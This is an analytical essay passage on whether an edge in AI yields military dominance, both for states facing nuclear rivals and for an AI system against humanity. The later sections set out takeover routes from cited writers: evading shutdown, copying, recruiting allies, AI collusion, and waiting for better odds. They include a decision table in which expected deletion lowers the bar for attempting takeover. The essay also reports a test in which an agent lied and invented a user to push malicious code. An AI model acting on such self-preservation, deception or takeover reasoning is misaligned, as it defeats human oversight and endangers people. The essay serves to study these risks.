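The war in Ukraine hasn't tested that, because most drones there still have remote human pilots or use only simple automation. Lindsay and Goldfarb's argument is also weaker for newer AI systems, which can plan and carry out long tasks in addition to making predictions. A government may still want a person to make the final judgement, but the technology wouldn't require it.

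### What these wars can't show about far more capable systems

None of these wars can show what would happen if one side had AI far more capable than people. In all of them, people chose the aims and planned the campaigns, and AI did narrower jobs, such as suggesting targets or steering a drone in its last few seconds of flight. The people on the other side could usually work out what was happening to them.

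Older statistics similarly provide little evidence about enormous gaps in technology. Scharre cites Biddle's finding that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the two sides' technology was less than three years apart on average. That may be why the better-equipped side won only half of the wars in Biddle's data.

The engineers who quickly developed countermeasures in Ukraine had weeks or months to study each new device. They might never catch up with an AI system that could design and test a replacement within hours, though the system's owner would still need factories to build it.

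Iran faced an enormous gap in aircraft, weapons and money, but the Americans had no comparable lead in understanding what the Iranian government would do. A more capable system might have foreseen the closure of the strait and planned for it, or advised against the war, but it would still have needed someone to dig the uranium out from under the rubble.

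## A state with a lead in AI against nuclear-armed rivals

American advocates of an AI race have China and Russia in mind as rivals. Both have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have when the United States bombed it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a state with superintelligence would defeat even nuclear-armed rivals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he imagines billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human scientists, inventing weapons and making a century of military progress in under ten years. Hackers could cripple an enemy's forces, robot factories could make drones by the billion, and mouse-sized drones could sabotage the enemy's nuclear weapons. He argues that a country with a lead of a couple of years would dominate all others.

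He cites the Gulf War as his precedent, crediting a technological lead of 20 to 30 years with destroying the Iraqi army in 100 hours. But Biddle's simulation showed that Iraqi mistakes made that technology far more effective. The Coalition also aimed only to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

Aschenbrenner is right only if a lead in AI becomes a lead in military research, and that research produces weapons that armed forces can use. Those weapons then have to disarm nuclear rivals, and the leading state has to stay ahead afterwards.

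### How large the lead is

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so their lag behind the best closed models gives a rough measure of the American lead. Epoch AI, a research group, found that this lag had averaged four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI comparison put it at three months.

The gap in hacking ability, which matters more for war, seems to be slightly wider. The UK's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

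The measured lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. All these comparisons cover released models, so they would miss a lead a company kept inside its own data centres.

A century of progress in ten years means research runs at ten times its normal speed. The table shows how much ordinary progress leads of different lengths would equal at that speed and at 80 times normal speed.

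| Lead in AI | Research 10 times faster | Research 80 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| 7 months | About 6 years | About 47 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 160 years |

If technology advanced at ten times its normal speed, a two-year lead would equal twenty years of normal progress, which matches the gap Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. A three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. The two sides in the wars Biddle studied from 1956 to 1992 were about that far apart on average, and the better-equipped side won only half of those wars.

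Aschenbrenner replies that a lead of months could still be decisive if AI improved fast enough, because a few months might separate systems about as capable as people from far superior ones. According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of this view also expect a small lead to grow once AI systems do the AI research, since the better system would improve itself faster. But to fit 20 years of military research into three months, a state would have to do it 80 times faster than normal, and much of that research involves building and testing things.

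A rival could also catch up by stealing the technology. Aschenbrenner expects China to take the key algorithms, or the finished model, unless American labs become much more secure. But China would still need chips to run a stolen model. In 2024 he judged that a Huawei AI chip gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He thought China might make up for this by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States. If it can't, a theft could give China an equally capable system, but America would still have more computing power and could run more copies.

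### From research to armed forces

An AI system might design a superb drone in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build it. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that a new weapon needs factories and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things, and that armed forces then have to work out how to use it. He suspects that the country that makes its arms industry far more productive will gain the most militarily from AI, and that doing so depends more on government and society than on AI.

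The country with the best AI may not be the one that uses it most effectively. Ukraine, for example, makes far more drones than the US Army is buying. Karl Mueller, in the same Perry World House collection, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first because they expect to use it more effectively.

Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove the bottleneck by building more robots, and he thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. Even at that rate, a state would need years to build an overwhelming force, and a rival would have those years to notice and respond. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3, the first is about 1.6 times as large after two years and ten times as large after ten.

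Training and doctrine might be easier for robots than for human armies. Drones have none of the class or ethnic divisions that keep some armies from learning the modern system, and a dictator might trust them to act without orders if they obeyed only him. A software update could teach all of them a new tactic overnight, although someone would still have to discover which tactics work against a live enemy.

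Cyberattacks need no new factories, which makes them the most plausible way to turn a short lead into military power. Fearon accepts that AI that could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its owner's could greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a while. He thinks a cyberattack would put nuclear forces out of action only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy recovered.

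### Why disarming a nuclear power is harder than winning battles

The harder of Katzke and Futerman's two conditions for a decisive military advantage is that the leading state can undermine its rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Winning on the battlefield does not do this by itself, because a state can use nuclear weapons against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, a point Fearon takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling.

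North Korea shows how much nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now even the United States can't safely invade it. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may therefore prevail even if the other side has a better army.

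An attacker can make many mistakes and still win a battle, but even a few could be disastrous when the target has hydrogen bombs. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of some 300 missiles, as a sign of what missile defence could do. If a defence had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 300 nuclear warheads, three would get through on average. Assuming each interception is independent, the chance of stopping all 300 would be only about 5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping them all, the defence would need to be 99.98 percent reliable against each one.

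The attacker would do better to strike first and use its defences against the surviving warheads. If a surprise attack destroyed all but nine of the 300 warheads, the same defence would have about a 91 percent chance of stopping all nine. Those odds are good enough to frighten a rival, but the attacker would still have about a 9 percent chance of losing at least one city. Failures would probably not be independent, because a single missed submarine could carry dozens of warheads and a software flaw could affect every interceptor.

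Fearon doubts that anyone could calculate such a probability reliably, because nobody can rehearse the attack. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together on the first attempt. An AI system could run simulations, but these would depend on assumptions about the enemy that its owner couldn't check.

The target could also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon lists bombers that stay in the air, decoys, codes printed on paper, and submarines hidden in lakes such as Russia's Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Some of these measures would make an accidental war more likely.

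Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find even the quietest of today's submarines, and that factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But an enemy that saw this coming would change its forces. He and Fearon therefore disagree partly about whether rivals would have time to adapt. Countermeasures like Fearon's should work if rivals have several years. They are less likely to work if the leader goes from a laboratory result to a working weapon in months, because a new class of submarine takes many years to build, though decoys and dispersal are much quicker.

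Fearon also objects that nobody can argue sensibly about a superintelligence with unlimited capabilities. He admits he would have no answer to a system that could brainwash an enemy's leaders. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence that deterrence will hold, but it gives no positive reason to expect deterrence to fail.

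A state could gain a great deal from a lead in AI even if it couldn't overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue opponents while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Subnuclear dominance could be enough to defeat most countries, since most have no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that better targeting might also help China against American forces in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan.

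### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI race is therefore self-defeating, because the assumptions that make winning seem essential also make it rational for the losing state to start a war. That state might bomb the leader's data centres and chip factories, or attack them with software, and hope that the leader wouldn't risk a nuclear war in response. It would have to attack before the leader finished the system, because a decisive advantage would mean that rivals could no longer deter the leader.

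Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already restrains the great powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin by spying on its rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt the AI's training, openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally fire missiles at it. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and wouldn't protect it from hackers or disloyal staff.

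The best objections concern whether the threat is believable. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks would be less risky than missiles, but it is unclear whether they would stop a well-protected project. Rendall and colleagues still think a government might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively, as the United States did when it accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

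MAIM also lacks the clear trigger that made nuclear deterrence work. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a dangerous training run may look like an ordinary one from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues note that sabotage would be easier to hide because the outcome of a training run is hard to predict. But sabotage that the victim mistakes for a bug delays the project without deterring anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and a publicly understood ladder of escalation to reduce these problems, so MAIM would need much more cooperation than a threat alone would.

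If AI improves gradually, rivals have time to interfere but less reason to, because they can keep up. A sudden improvement would give them a much stronger reason to interfere, but they may find out about it too late. Mueller adds that a country planning to copy the leader's work would be foolish to destroy it.

### Staying ahead

The American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, is a closer precedent for a lead in superintelligence than the Gulf War is. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but the United States attacked neither country. It had far fewer bombs in the 1940s than it did later, so it might not have been able to disarm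 the Soviet Union easily, but a state can also let a monopoly expire because it isn't willing to kill enough people to keep it.

A leading state that did act would have to stop its rivals from building AI, perhaps for decades. According to Amadori and colleagues, it could use force, make threats, or offer its rivals a deal once they knew they had lost. Bombing might destroy the large data centres, but the attacker might not know what had survived, as happened with Iran's nuclear programme.

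Aschenbrenner expects mass surveillance and obedient robot police to make a dictator's rule permanent. Many occupiers were defeated because they lacked willing informants and collaborators, and such machines could make up for that lack. But the leading state would first have to get them into its rival's territory, and a nuclear-armed government could threaten retaliation to keep them out.

### False confidence

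A lead can cause a war if someone believes it is decisive, even if it isn't. Michael O'Hanlon argues in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that aggressors often start wars because they expect to win quickly, often counting on new technology to do so. In 1914, Germany believed it could defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia, partly because of its railways and weapons industry. Hitler sent troops into the Soviet Union in 1941 without winter coats. The United States expected too much from helicopters and bombing in Vietnam, and from precision weapons in Iraq in 2003.

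These examples are telling, but O'Hanlon chose them and didn't count how often such optimism proves right. He accepts that quick victories happen. Technology also wasn't always the source of the mistake. He suggests, for example, that Vladimir Putin may have expected an easy war in Ukraine in 2022 because he had seized Crimea so easily in 2014.

AI could make this kind of mistake more common. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count aircraft and missiles but not AI capability, so each side may conclude that it is ahead. A country might also go to war without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computers. Even researchers with full access to open models get estimates of the capability gap that range from four to ten months, depending on the benchmark. A general judging a secret foreign system would have far less information.

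In the Perry World House collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that the balance could change within weeks or months. A government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might feel it had to strike first, even on poor information. Fearon sees a small effect in the other direction, because officers who suspect that hackers have compromised their systems should be less confident about attacking. But he too thinks that two governments that each fear a first strike could stumble into war during a crisis. If Fearon is right that a disarming strike would fail, the danger comes from leaders who think one could succeed.

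### Gaps larger than any on record

The strongest reply to these doubts is that history contains nothing like the gap superintelligence might create. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if companies keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down. Aschenbrenner compares this to living through the whole twentieth century in a few years, from cavalry and trenches to stealth aircraft and nuclear missiles.

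If so, we can learn very little about the outcome from the wars Biddle studied between states with similar weapons, and the colonial wars are a better guide. Good tactics might not have saved the Mahdist state at Omdurman, and they might not save a modern army from weapons a century more advanced than its own. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if only one state had superintelligence, it might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

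Unlike Moctezuma, a nuclear-armed state could destroy its enemy's cities. Most weapons become useless when the enemy gets far enough ahead, as a spear is against a tank, but a hydrogen bomb from the 1960s would destroy a modern city as thoroughly as a city of its own time if someone could get it there. Even a hundred-year lead would therefore not disarm a nuclear power unless it included a way to find or stop almost every bomb, though a century of progress might well include one. The leader wouldn't need that ability against the many countries without nuclear weapons.

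## An AI system against human institutions: which factors matter

An AI system acting for itself would start without the army, factories and territory that a state with a lead in AI already has, and its computers would be in countries governed by the people it opposed. But it would have advantages that no state has ever had, such as the ability to copy itself. Some lessons of past wars therefore apply to it better than others.

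### Possible routes to a takeover

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together. He estimates in a Cold Takes essay that soon after training the first such system, a company could run enough copies to equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy more hardware. People could still switch off the AIs' servers, so they would first need some that were safe from shutdown. They could then build up weapons and robots until they were stronger than everyone else. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

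Daniel Kokotajlo, who drew lessons for AI from the Spanish conquests, has also written an essay on weapons that might matter in a war in 2040. He lists drone swarms, guns that aim themselves and cheap rockets, but ranks better command, communication and intelligence above everything else combined. He thinks a small group might be able to take over the world if AI gave it all this 20 years early. He admits that he has no official expertise in the subject, and he considers persuasion and politics a far more likely route to an AI takeover.

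Other writers have argued that a contender needs more power than everyone else combined. On this view, it must either start out as strong as a great power or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while. They think rapid growth in one place is unlikely because progress in AI will probably spread across many companies and countries. The AIs Karnofsky describes aim to become stronger than all of humanity. Kokotajlo denies that such superiority is necessary, since Cortés gained most of his strength from allies along the way.

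AI systems might together pass this test even if no single one did, and they could take over without a war. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Paul Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People who later regretted this couldn't reverse it, because the AIs would be more powerful than humans and would do almost everything in the world.

### Christiano's warning

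Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If development continued as fast as possible, he said, the odds were "something like a coin flip". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens, and that even a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

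A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. That estimate allows for some slowing, and he thinks the risk at full speed is significantly higher. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

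Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises Christiano's scenario. In it, AI agents gain control of the company that built them and escape from it. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the American government.

These probabilities are an expert's judgement, not the output of a model or a dataset. His change of view still deserves attention because he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). But Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the expert might have described much the same world in 2016. His warning is therefore mainly about how soon very capable AI could arrive, and less about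 whether such an AI would win.

### When an AI would try

An AI that could take over might prefer not to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that a rational AI would compare its best plan for taking over with its best alternative, such as continuing to do its job. It would consider its chance of success, how much it wanted the result, how much it disliked the steps required, and how bad failure would be.

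In a later essay, Carlsmith compares this to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company with a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. She might decline because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, or fears the police.

Suppose an AI gives a score of S to a successful takeover, F to a failed one and B to making no attempt. An attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is greater than (B − F) / (S − F). The scores in the table are invented.

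| Situation | Success | Failure | Behaving | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| The AI dislikes lying or killing to get there | 75 | 0 | 60 | 80% |
| The AI is happier with its present work | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80% |
| Failure has mild consequences | 100 | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| The AI expects its developers to delete it soon | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |

Carlsmith's main point is that the classic arguments for AI takeover assume the AI could win very easily and in many different ways. With a 99 percent chance of success, it would attempt a takeover in every row of the table. With a 50 percent chance, it would attempt one only in the last two rows, so its exact motives would matter a great deal. A large capability edge therefore makes a takeover attempt both more likely and more likely to succeed.

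Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, objected that a violent takeover would have downsides for AIs, which gives them a reason to avoid it. He pointed out that people whose values differ from their neighbours' rarely try to overpower them. This is good evidence about contenders of roughly equal strength, but weaker evidence about an AI that expects to win, since hardly anyone has ever been able to overpower all their neighbours at little risk.

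An AI could also wait until its chances improved. Karnofsky compares such systems to revolutionaries, who mostly avoid doomed attacks and wait for an opportunity to act together. If an AI is patient and judges its chances well, it is little reassurance that it hasn't attempted anything. The attempts people see would come mostly from AIs that were impatient or mistaken about their chances. The record of wars is selective in a similar way, because it leaves out disputes in which one side gave way.

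But waiting is risky for the AI, because developers regularly replace their models. A system that expected its developers to delete it might act even if it would probably fail, as in the last row of the table. If it failed, people would get a warning that a more patient system would not give them.

### Skill in using forces

Biddle's finding that skill can outweigh equipment is much less reassuring if AI's main advantage is skill than if it is better weapons. In simulations of the battle of 73 Easting, the Iraqis did far better with the same weapons once they stopped making two mistakes. An AI that planned and coordinated well might likewise achieve far more with ordinary equipment than the equipment's previous users did.

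However, the modern system depends on what thousands of soldiers do under fire. An AI that had studied every infantry manual would still need people or robots able to carry out the tactics. It would also have had little practice, because major wars are rare. Lindsay and Goldfarb expect AI to be weakest at strategy partly for this reason.

Human defenders could apply Biddle's lesson too, by dispersing and hiding from an AI's weapons, and they could use other AI systems to help them plan. Greater skill would very probably still help an AI, but it is hard to say how much, because every army in Biddle's evidence consisted of people, and the best of them were not much more intelligent than the rest.

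### Numbers and copying

Sri Lanka's government defeated the Tamil Tigers partly because it had more soldiers, but China lost the Opium Wars to Britain despite its greater numbers. The advantage of numbers depended on how much each extra soldier could do. Extra copies of a skilled AI would be more useful than extra untrained conscripts, and they would need no training. Britain had to train every soldier it sent to replace its dead at Isandlwana, whereas an AI could replace a lost copy in moments if it still had a computer to run on.

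The supply of chips limits how many copies of an AI can run. If a company's data centres could run 300 million copies, an AI that controlled 1 percent of that capacity could run 3 million, which is more than the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces.

The copies would have no bodies, though, and Lanchester's equations apply only to units that can shoot. Three million copies could do a huge amount of research or talk to a great many people, but to guard a bridge they would have to control a machine or persuade a person to stand there. They might also all share the same weakness, so a trick that fooled one would fool the rest. Copying would almost certainly help an AI with mental work, but it is much less certain that this would give it physical control.

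### Electricity, factories and human workers

Supply has limited many capable forces. Samori Touré trained good riflemen but could never make enough cartridges, and the Afghan air force needed foreign contractors to keep its aircraft flying. An AI needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people run the power stations and factories that provide them.

An AI's clearest disadvantage today is that humans can shut it down. Karnofsky accepts that this threat would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of AIs would find some way to protect itself. His essay describes several possibilities, which he calls speculative, and no historical case shows that any of them would work.

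Soldiers who attempt a coup face a similar difficulty. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, says in episode 46 of AXRP (2025) that soldiers may declare a coup and then find that the rest of the government and important businesses won't go along with it. An AI that seized a data centre could meet the same refusal from the engineers who run the electricity grid, unless machines already did their work.

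The value of this protection therefore depends on how quickly robots improve. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. Repairing a power line in a storm would require much more capable robots. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

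People are coming to depend on AI. In the future Christiano described in 2021, people couldn't switch the AIs off because they would have no other way to get the work done. An AI that rebelled now would certainly be hindered by its physical dependence on people, but after a few decades of automation, mutual dependence might hinder people more than AI.

### Human allies

Local allies made up most of the force that took Tenochtitlan and most of the army Britain used to rule India. An AI without robots would need human help even more than Cortés did. It could talk to millions of people at once in their own languages, and Karnofsky suggests it might win them over with money, threats or promises of good treatment after a takeover. Paul MacDonald found that conquerors did best where they already had many ties to local elites. Officials and executives already use AI systems in their work, which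 could give an AI similar ties.

AI systems sometimes try to manipulate people who get in their way. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports one of Christiano's examples, from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude submitted malicious code to a software project. When the project's human maintainer became an obstacle, the agent lied and invented a user to support its request. However, deceiving one person is much easier than holding a coalition together through a war.

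Tlaxcala's leaders had a powerful enemy nearby and no idea what Spanish rule would be like. People today have heard many warnings about AI, so fewer might join a side openly led by one. They might be more willing if they thought they were helping their own country or party against another, which is one reason to take Kokotajlo's emphasis on politics seriously. Human allies would probably help an AI a great deal and might be essential at first. How many it could recruit, and whether they would stay after a defeat, is mostly guesswork.

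### Resolve

Strong states have often given up because their opponents cared more about winning. An AI would not have to answer to voters tired of the war or to the families of dead soldiers, so it would not face the pressures that drove the United States out of Vietnam. Like Sri Lanka's government in its civil war, it might also have nowhere to withdraw to.

Humans would have everything to lose, and Andrew Mack's argument suggests they would therefore fight extremely hard. But first they would have to agree that they were under attack. Shutting down important AI systems would be expensive, and the companies and governments that relied on them would want strong evidence. Karnofsky thinks the full extent of the threat could remain unclear even after some AIs had obviously begun gathering resources for themselves. He adds that these AIs might become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate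 to attack them, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

An AI's resolve would depend on its motives. An AI that cared only slightly about power might stop at the first sign of trouble, while another might accept any loss. Past wars offer almost no guidance on which is more likely, since even the most determined armies were made up of people who wanted to live.

### Whether AI systems would act together

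Karnofsky rejects the idea that different companies' AIs would keep one another in check. He argues that if the AIs all had goals different from people's and were willing to cooperate with one another, only their combined strength compared with humanity's would matter. His conclusion depends mostly on the AIs being willing to cooperate.

Carlsmith argues that AIs might cooperate against people because they want the same thing, or because they make a deal that each expects to benefit from. Copies of one model are the most likely to share a goal, but even they could be rivals if each wanted power for itself, as clones of a selfish person would. In a deal between AIs with different goals, each would get only part of the gains from a takeover, so each would want better odds of success before joining.

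Carlsmith also doubts that the first superintelligence could necessarily take over alone. It would appear in a world that already had many slightly weaker AIs, including some that its developers used to monitor it and improve their security. But if people need powerful AIs to restrain other powerful AIs, they are in danger whenever several of them rebel, even without coordinating. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a fault in one model's motives may well exist in others.

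In 1857, most of the East India Company's Bengal army rebelled, and Britain relied on other Indian soldiers to help defeat the rebels. If those soldiers had joined the rebellion, Britain's better weapons might not have been enough to keep India. People facing a rebellious AI could similarly depend on other AIs staying loyal.

Perfect unity may not be necessary either. The Spaniards in Peru eventually fought a war among themselves, but only after they had taken Cuzco. AIs with incompatible goals might likewise cooperate long enough to defeat people and settle their differences afterwards. Whether AIs would cooperate is among the most important and least certain of these factors.

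### Time for defenders to adapt

Russia and Ukraine have usually found ways to counter each other's new weapons within months, but they had to survive the first attacks to do so. Governments would have many chances to respond to an AI takeover that built up over several years, but might have none if it succeeded within days.

How much time they would have depends partly on how fast AI improves. Better AI could make AI research more efficient, which would produce still better AI without additional chips. Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that this feedback loop will cause an enormous leap in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Kokotajlo told Patel that people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially. Even Erdil's estimate is high enough that it would be reckless to plan on having decades.

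The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2024), in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, expected AI to make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years, mainly by improving techniques that attackers already used. Defenders may therefore not always need new methods, since good security practice against those techniques should remain useful. Biddle similarly found that, in land warfare, new weapons did the most damage to armies that left themselves exposed.

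But many organisations don't follow good practice, just as many armies never master the modern system. According to Constantin, Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks fixing the companies' security would take at least several months and possibly a year, and he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within about the same time. He therefore wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, though he admits few people share this view.

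The British assessment also covered only the next two years. A far more capable AI might find weaknesses that no defender knew about, and existing good practice might not stop it, so the assessment is only weak evidence about superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that governments should make resilience their main approach to AI's risks. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand damage and keep working, for example by running hospitals and water supplies when their computers fail. They also think that how fast people and organisations change limits how quickly AI can affect the world. If they are right, defenders have more time than Christiano fears, but slow change could also delay the resilience measures.

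Unlike defences against particular attacks, resilience doesn't require anyone to predict what an AI will do. A country that could manage for a month without its AI systems could also switch them off on suspicion alone. In Carlsmith's framework, this lowers the AI's chance of success and so makes a takeover attempt less attractive. More time would almost certainly help the defenders, provided they used it and the AI didn't gain strength faster than they did.

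### Information about the population

Occupiers have often lost because they couldn't tell insurgents from everyone else. Kokotajlo thinks a side with a large enough lead in sensors and software could make insurgency impossible in the areas it occupied, because its cameras would track everything that moved. An AI that could also understand people's messages and calls might need very few informants. It might even predict how governments would react, which American planners failed to do in Iran.

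The evidence doesn't show that AI surveillance would make resistance impossible. Software greatly increased the number of targets Israel identified in Gaza, but Hamas still had thousands of armed men two years later. An AI would depend on phones and cameras, which people could abandon or destroy, though doing so would make both daily life and organising resistance harder. Better information would very probably help an AI control a population, but it is uncertain whether it could replace cooperation altogether, because identifying people who refuse to work doesn't get their work done.

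### Whether the aim requires occupation

The poor record of recent occupiers is the best historical reason to doubt that a capability edge brings lasting control. But most of them needed something from the people they occupied, such as a friendly government that could survive without them. An AI that wanted only land, energy and computers might need nothing from the population.

Such an AI could treat people as an obstacle to remove. That is closer to what Sullivan calls brute-force aims, which major powers usually achieve. Guerrillas beat an occupier by inflicting losses until it decides that staying isn't worth them, and this works poorly against an opponent that doesn't intend to leave and doesn't need people's obedience. The success of past insurgencies is therefore much less reassuring about an AI of this kind than about a state that used AI to conquer its neighbours.

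Even if an AI didn't need people's compliance, defeating everyone could still be very hard. Major powers achieved their brute-force aims against one government at a time, usually a weak one, and no army has ever fought all of humanity. Nuclear weapons would protect people less against an AI than they protect states against each other, because an AI has no cities of its own to threaten and its servers are among the people it is fighting. But governments have many other ways to damage servers and power lines on their own territory, so the AI would be vulnerable unless it could defend this infrastructure or spread itself widely.

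An AI might also gain control without killing people or occupying territory. In Christiano's 2021 account, people willingly hand over work to AIs because the AIs do it well. Military history provides little evidence about this route, because the decisive steps happen before any fighting starts.

An AI that chose force would still need people until it had machines to run its power stations and make its chips. If it killed too many of them before then, its own computers would stop. It would also have to get the survivors to do their jobs, so it would depend on people's cooperation, as the Americans did in Vietnam and the British did in India. Each advance in automation would reduce that dependence, so an AI that could wait would have good reason to let people finish automating the work before using force.
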